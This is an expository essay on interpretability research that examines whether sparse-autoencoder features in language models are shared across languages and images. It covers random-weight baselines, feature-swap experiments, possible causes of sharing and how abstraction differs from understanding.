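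Features in a random transformer may be easy to describe because the word "dog" still enters as the same vector every time, and layers of random weights preserve much of that regularity. An SAE can then learn a feature for "dog" that is described very well by "the word dog". Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They do not conclude that features of trained models are meaningless. Description scores did separate trained from random models in earlier work on a one-layer model, and to some extent in the smallest Pythia models.

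Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than automatic description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features, even though automatic descriptions could still score well.

A feature that responds to a concept in several languages is good evidence of learning, and better evidence than most features provide. The tokens for "bridge" and its Chinese translation enter a transformer with random weights as unrelated vectors, and the network could bring them together only by accident. A feature that responds to punctuation, numerals or names spelled the same in two languages isn't good evidence, because those can be identical tokens. Measuring the feature overlap between translations in a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the usual score comes from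 such tokens.

### What English-only dictionaries hide

The features in an SAE's dictionary also depend on its training text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) claims that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages poorly, because features that are frequent in English crowd out rarer features and the links between languages. To test this, the researchers trained two sets of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one using English Wikipedia and the other using equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages. Both sets had the same design and number of training steps.

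They then steered each model towards another output language while it translated or summarised text, using the difference between the average feature activations on that language and on all the others. In Gemma, the multilingual dictionaries beat the English ones on every reported measure of output language and output quality. The gains in Llama were smaller.

This is good evidence that English-only training weakens features for particular languages, but only indirect evidence about features for concepts, which the experiment did not count. The training runs were also short. The paper describes corpora of 2.1 billion tokens, but the 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens it lists total about 123 million. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that features might still have been changing much at that stage. If they were, chance could account for part of the difference between two particular dictionaries.

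If training on English alone hides a feature's response to Japanese, training on text alone should hide its response to images even more thoroughly. That seems hard to reconcile with the bridge feature, which responds to photographs even though Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on text.

An SAE trained only on text can have features that respond to images, because it can detect any input that lies along a direction it has learned. Photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge activate a direction in Sonnet that the SAE had already found in text. But a text-only SAE cannot have a feature for something that occurs only in images, such as a kind of lighting that nobody writes about. Similarly, an SAE trained only on English text would learn the directions that English shares with Japanese but not those that only Japanese uses.

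A feature is stronger evidence of abstraction when it responds to a kind of input that was absent from the dictionary's training data, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does with photographs. But the same gap in the data tends to make proportions too high, such as the share of features that respond in both of two languages. A dictionary trained on only one of the languages leaves out features that exist only in the other.

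### The same feature with the same effect

Even a feature that every dictionary finds might matter to later layers only in one language. Suppose that researchers raise a feature's activation by Δ. The change in the score of the right word in language L is roughly

effect in L ≈ Δ × (d · g_L)

where d is again the feature's direction and g_L is the gradient of that word's score. In an invented example, d · g is 0.3 when the model writes English and 0.02 when it writes Japanese. Raising the feature by 5 then adds 1.5 to the score of the English word and only 0.1 to that of the Japanese one. The feature could be equally active on text in both languages, and an experiment in English alone would never reveal the difference.

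A suitable experiment would change the same feature by the same amount in each language, and also while the model describes a photograph. The outputs should be translations of one another. The change should work at strengths that occur in ordinary text, and changing other features by the same amount should not have the same effect. Removing the feature should make the concept less likely to appear, whatever the language. Otherwise, the model may have been relying on something else. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to this among the cases so far, though they needed unnaturally high strengths.

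Bogdanov and Huang tried a different kind of test on many layers. They took the same problem in two languages, say French and German, and found the features active at corresponding positions in both solutions. They gave the French run the German strengths for those features, left everything else alone, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed:

change = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

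Here p is a token's probability before the swap and q its probability afterwards. If a feature has the same role in both languages, exchanging its strengths should do little harm. They divided the total change by the number of features swapped. The table gives this figure multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better, along with the share of active features that two languages had in common:

| Model and layer | Shared, ordinary SAE | Shared, SAE trained to share | Change per feature, ordinary SAE | Change per feature, SAE trained to share |
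|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 29 | 29.7% | 55.7% | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 27 | 4.1% | 17.2% | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3 mini, layer 20 | 16.1% | 39.0% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 | 89.6% | 91.6% | 8.8 | 16.4 |

Training the SAE to share features across languages made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer, but it made the features more interchangeable at only 39 of the 78 layers tested. Those 39 included all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but none of the 16 in Gemma. In the ordinary SAE at layer 15 of Gemma, two languages shared 96.5% of their active features, yet swapping the strengths of those features between the languages still changed the most likely next token 63% of the time.

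Those disruptions don't prove that the features work differently in each language. The researchers matched positions by counting back from the end of each solution, up to 500 tokens. At that distance, the French solution might be at an addition step while the German one is still at a multiplication step, so even a feature that works identically in both would have different strengths.

A small change is also ambiguous, because swapping a feature that has no effect on the model's output would do no harm either. Bogdanov and Huang partly address this with controls. Shuffling the donor's strengths among the same features did more damage than the ordinary swap in 13 of 14 comparisons, and taking the strengths from a different problem did more damage in 12 of 14. The strengths therefore usually carried information that the model used. Showing what a particular feature contributed would still require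 removing it.

### Why models might share features

Limited capacity is one possible reason models share features across languages. When a model packs many directions into few dimensions, each extra direction adds interference, so using one direction for a concept causes less interference than using a separate one for each language. If this were the main cause, small models should share the most, but Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in Haiku than in a smaller model, and Karne found more sharing in larger models across five sizes of Gemma. Small models may share less because they can't learn that two words mean the same thing. Size isn't the only influence, since the models that Bogdanov and Huang tested all had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters but shared anywhere from 1% to 96% of their active features. They suspect differences in architecture, but they tested only one model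 from each family except Qwen, and the families also differ in their training data.

A shared feature could also come directly from the training data. A web page with the same paragraph in French and English trains a model to use one to predict the other, and captioned pictures do the same for images and words. Such pairs seem to be essential for images. CLIP learns only from captioned pictures, and Venhoff and colleagues had to train a projector on them before a text model could use images. For languages, translations are probably helpful but not necessary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites a 2020 result by Conneau and colleagues that models can develop shared representations without any parallel text or common vocabulary.

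The remaining possibility is that features are shared because the texts and pictures are about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue more generally that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even across different designs and between text models and image models. On their account, the networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality because text and images are both partial records of it. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts both Korean and English texts about bridges well will arrive at similar structures for both, because the texts describe the same tolls, cables and traffic.

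The hypothesis concerns similar structure, which can exist without shared features. Suppose a model arranges a hundred animals by likeness in its first two dimensions when given English text, and in exactly the same pattern in its third and fourth when given Chinese. A measure that compares only the distances between the animals would score the two arrangements as identical, even though no single direction need respond to a cat in both languages. Lee and colleagues found an intermediate case in CLIP, where image and text features for one concept rise and fall together but point in different directions.

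In later work, Bogdanov and Huang object that convergence in structure does not imply interchangeable function. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among items and ignores rotations of the space. In Llama, training the SAE to share features raised CKA by as much as 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it made the features more interchangeable at only 7 of 17 layers. This is evidence against inferring interchangeability from similarity, but not against the hypothesis itself, because they compared languages within one model and changed only the dictionary.

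The random transformers studied by Heap and colleagues raise a different problem for claims of convergence. If untrained networks preserve much of the structure of their input, two networks could resemble each other to some extent without having learned anything about the world, so these claims need random networks as a baseline. The instability of SAE features is not strong evidence against convergence. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues showing that the spaces that features span are similar even across different language models, so models may well converge on the same regions while SAE dictionaries divide those regions differently.

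All three causes could operate together, but they lead to different predictions. If translations are the main cause of sharing, removing them from the training data should greatly reduce it. If the structure of the world is the main cause, sharing should remain after translations are removed, but be weaker for subjects that two languages treat differently, such as law or family relations.

### Abstraction and understanding

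An abstract feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would mean that the model represents the bridge the same way in any form and uses that representation the same way. It would not mean that the model understands what the bridge is. On most accounts, understanding also involves knowing how a thing relates to others, drawing correct conclusions about it and noticing when a claim about it makes no sense. A model could have one feature for the bridge in every language and still place the bridge in Los Angeles. It would then make the same mistake in Korean, Greek and English.

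CLIP could often recognise San Francisco, although Goh and colleagues found no neuron for it. A model might also reason well about a concept that it spreads over many features. The lack of a shared feature is therefore weak evidence that a model does not understand a concept.

In a related warning about deception features, Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A feature that responds to lies in ten languages would be direct evidence only of something like knowing about lies. To find out how well a model understands lying, one would have to test whether it can tell a lie from an honest mistake in unfamiliar stories in each of the ten languages.
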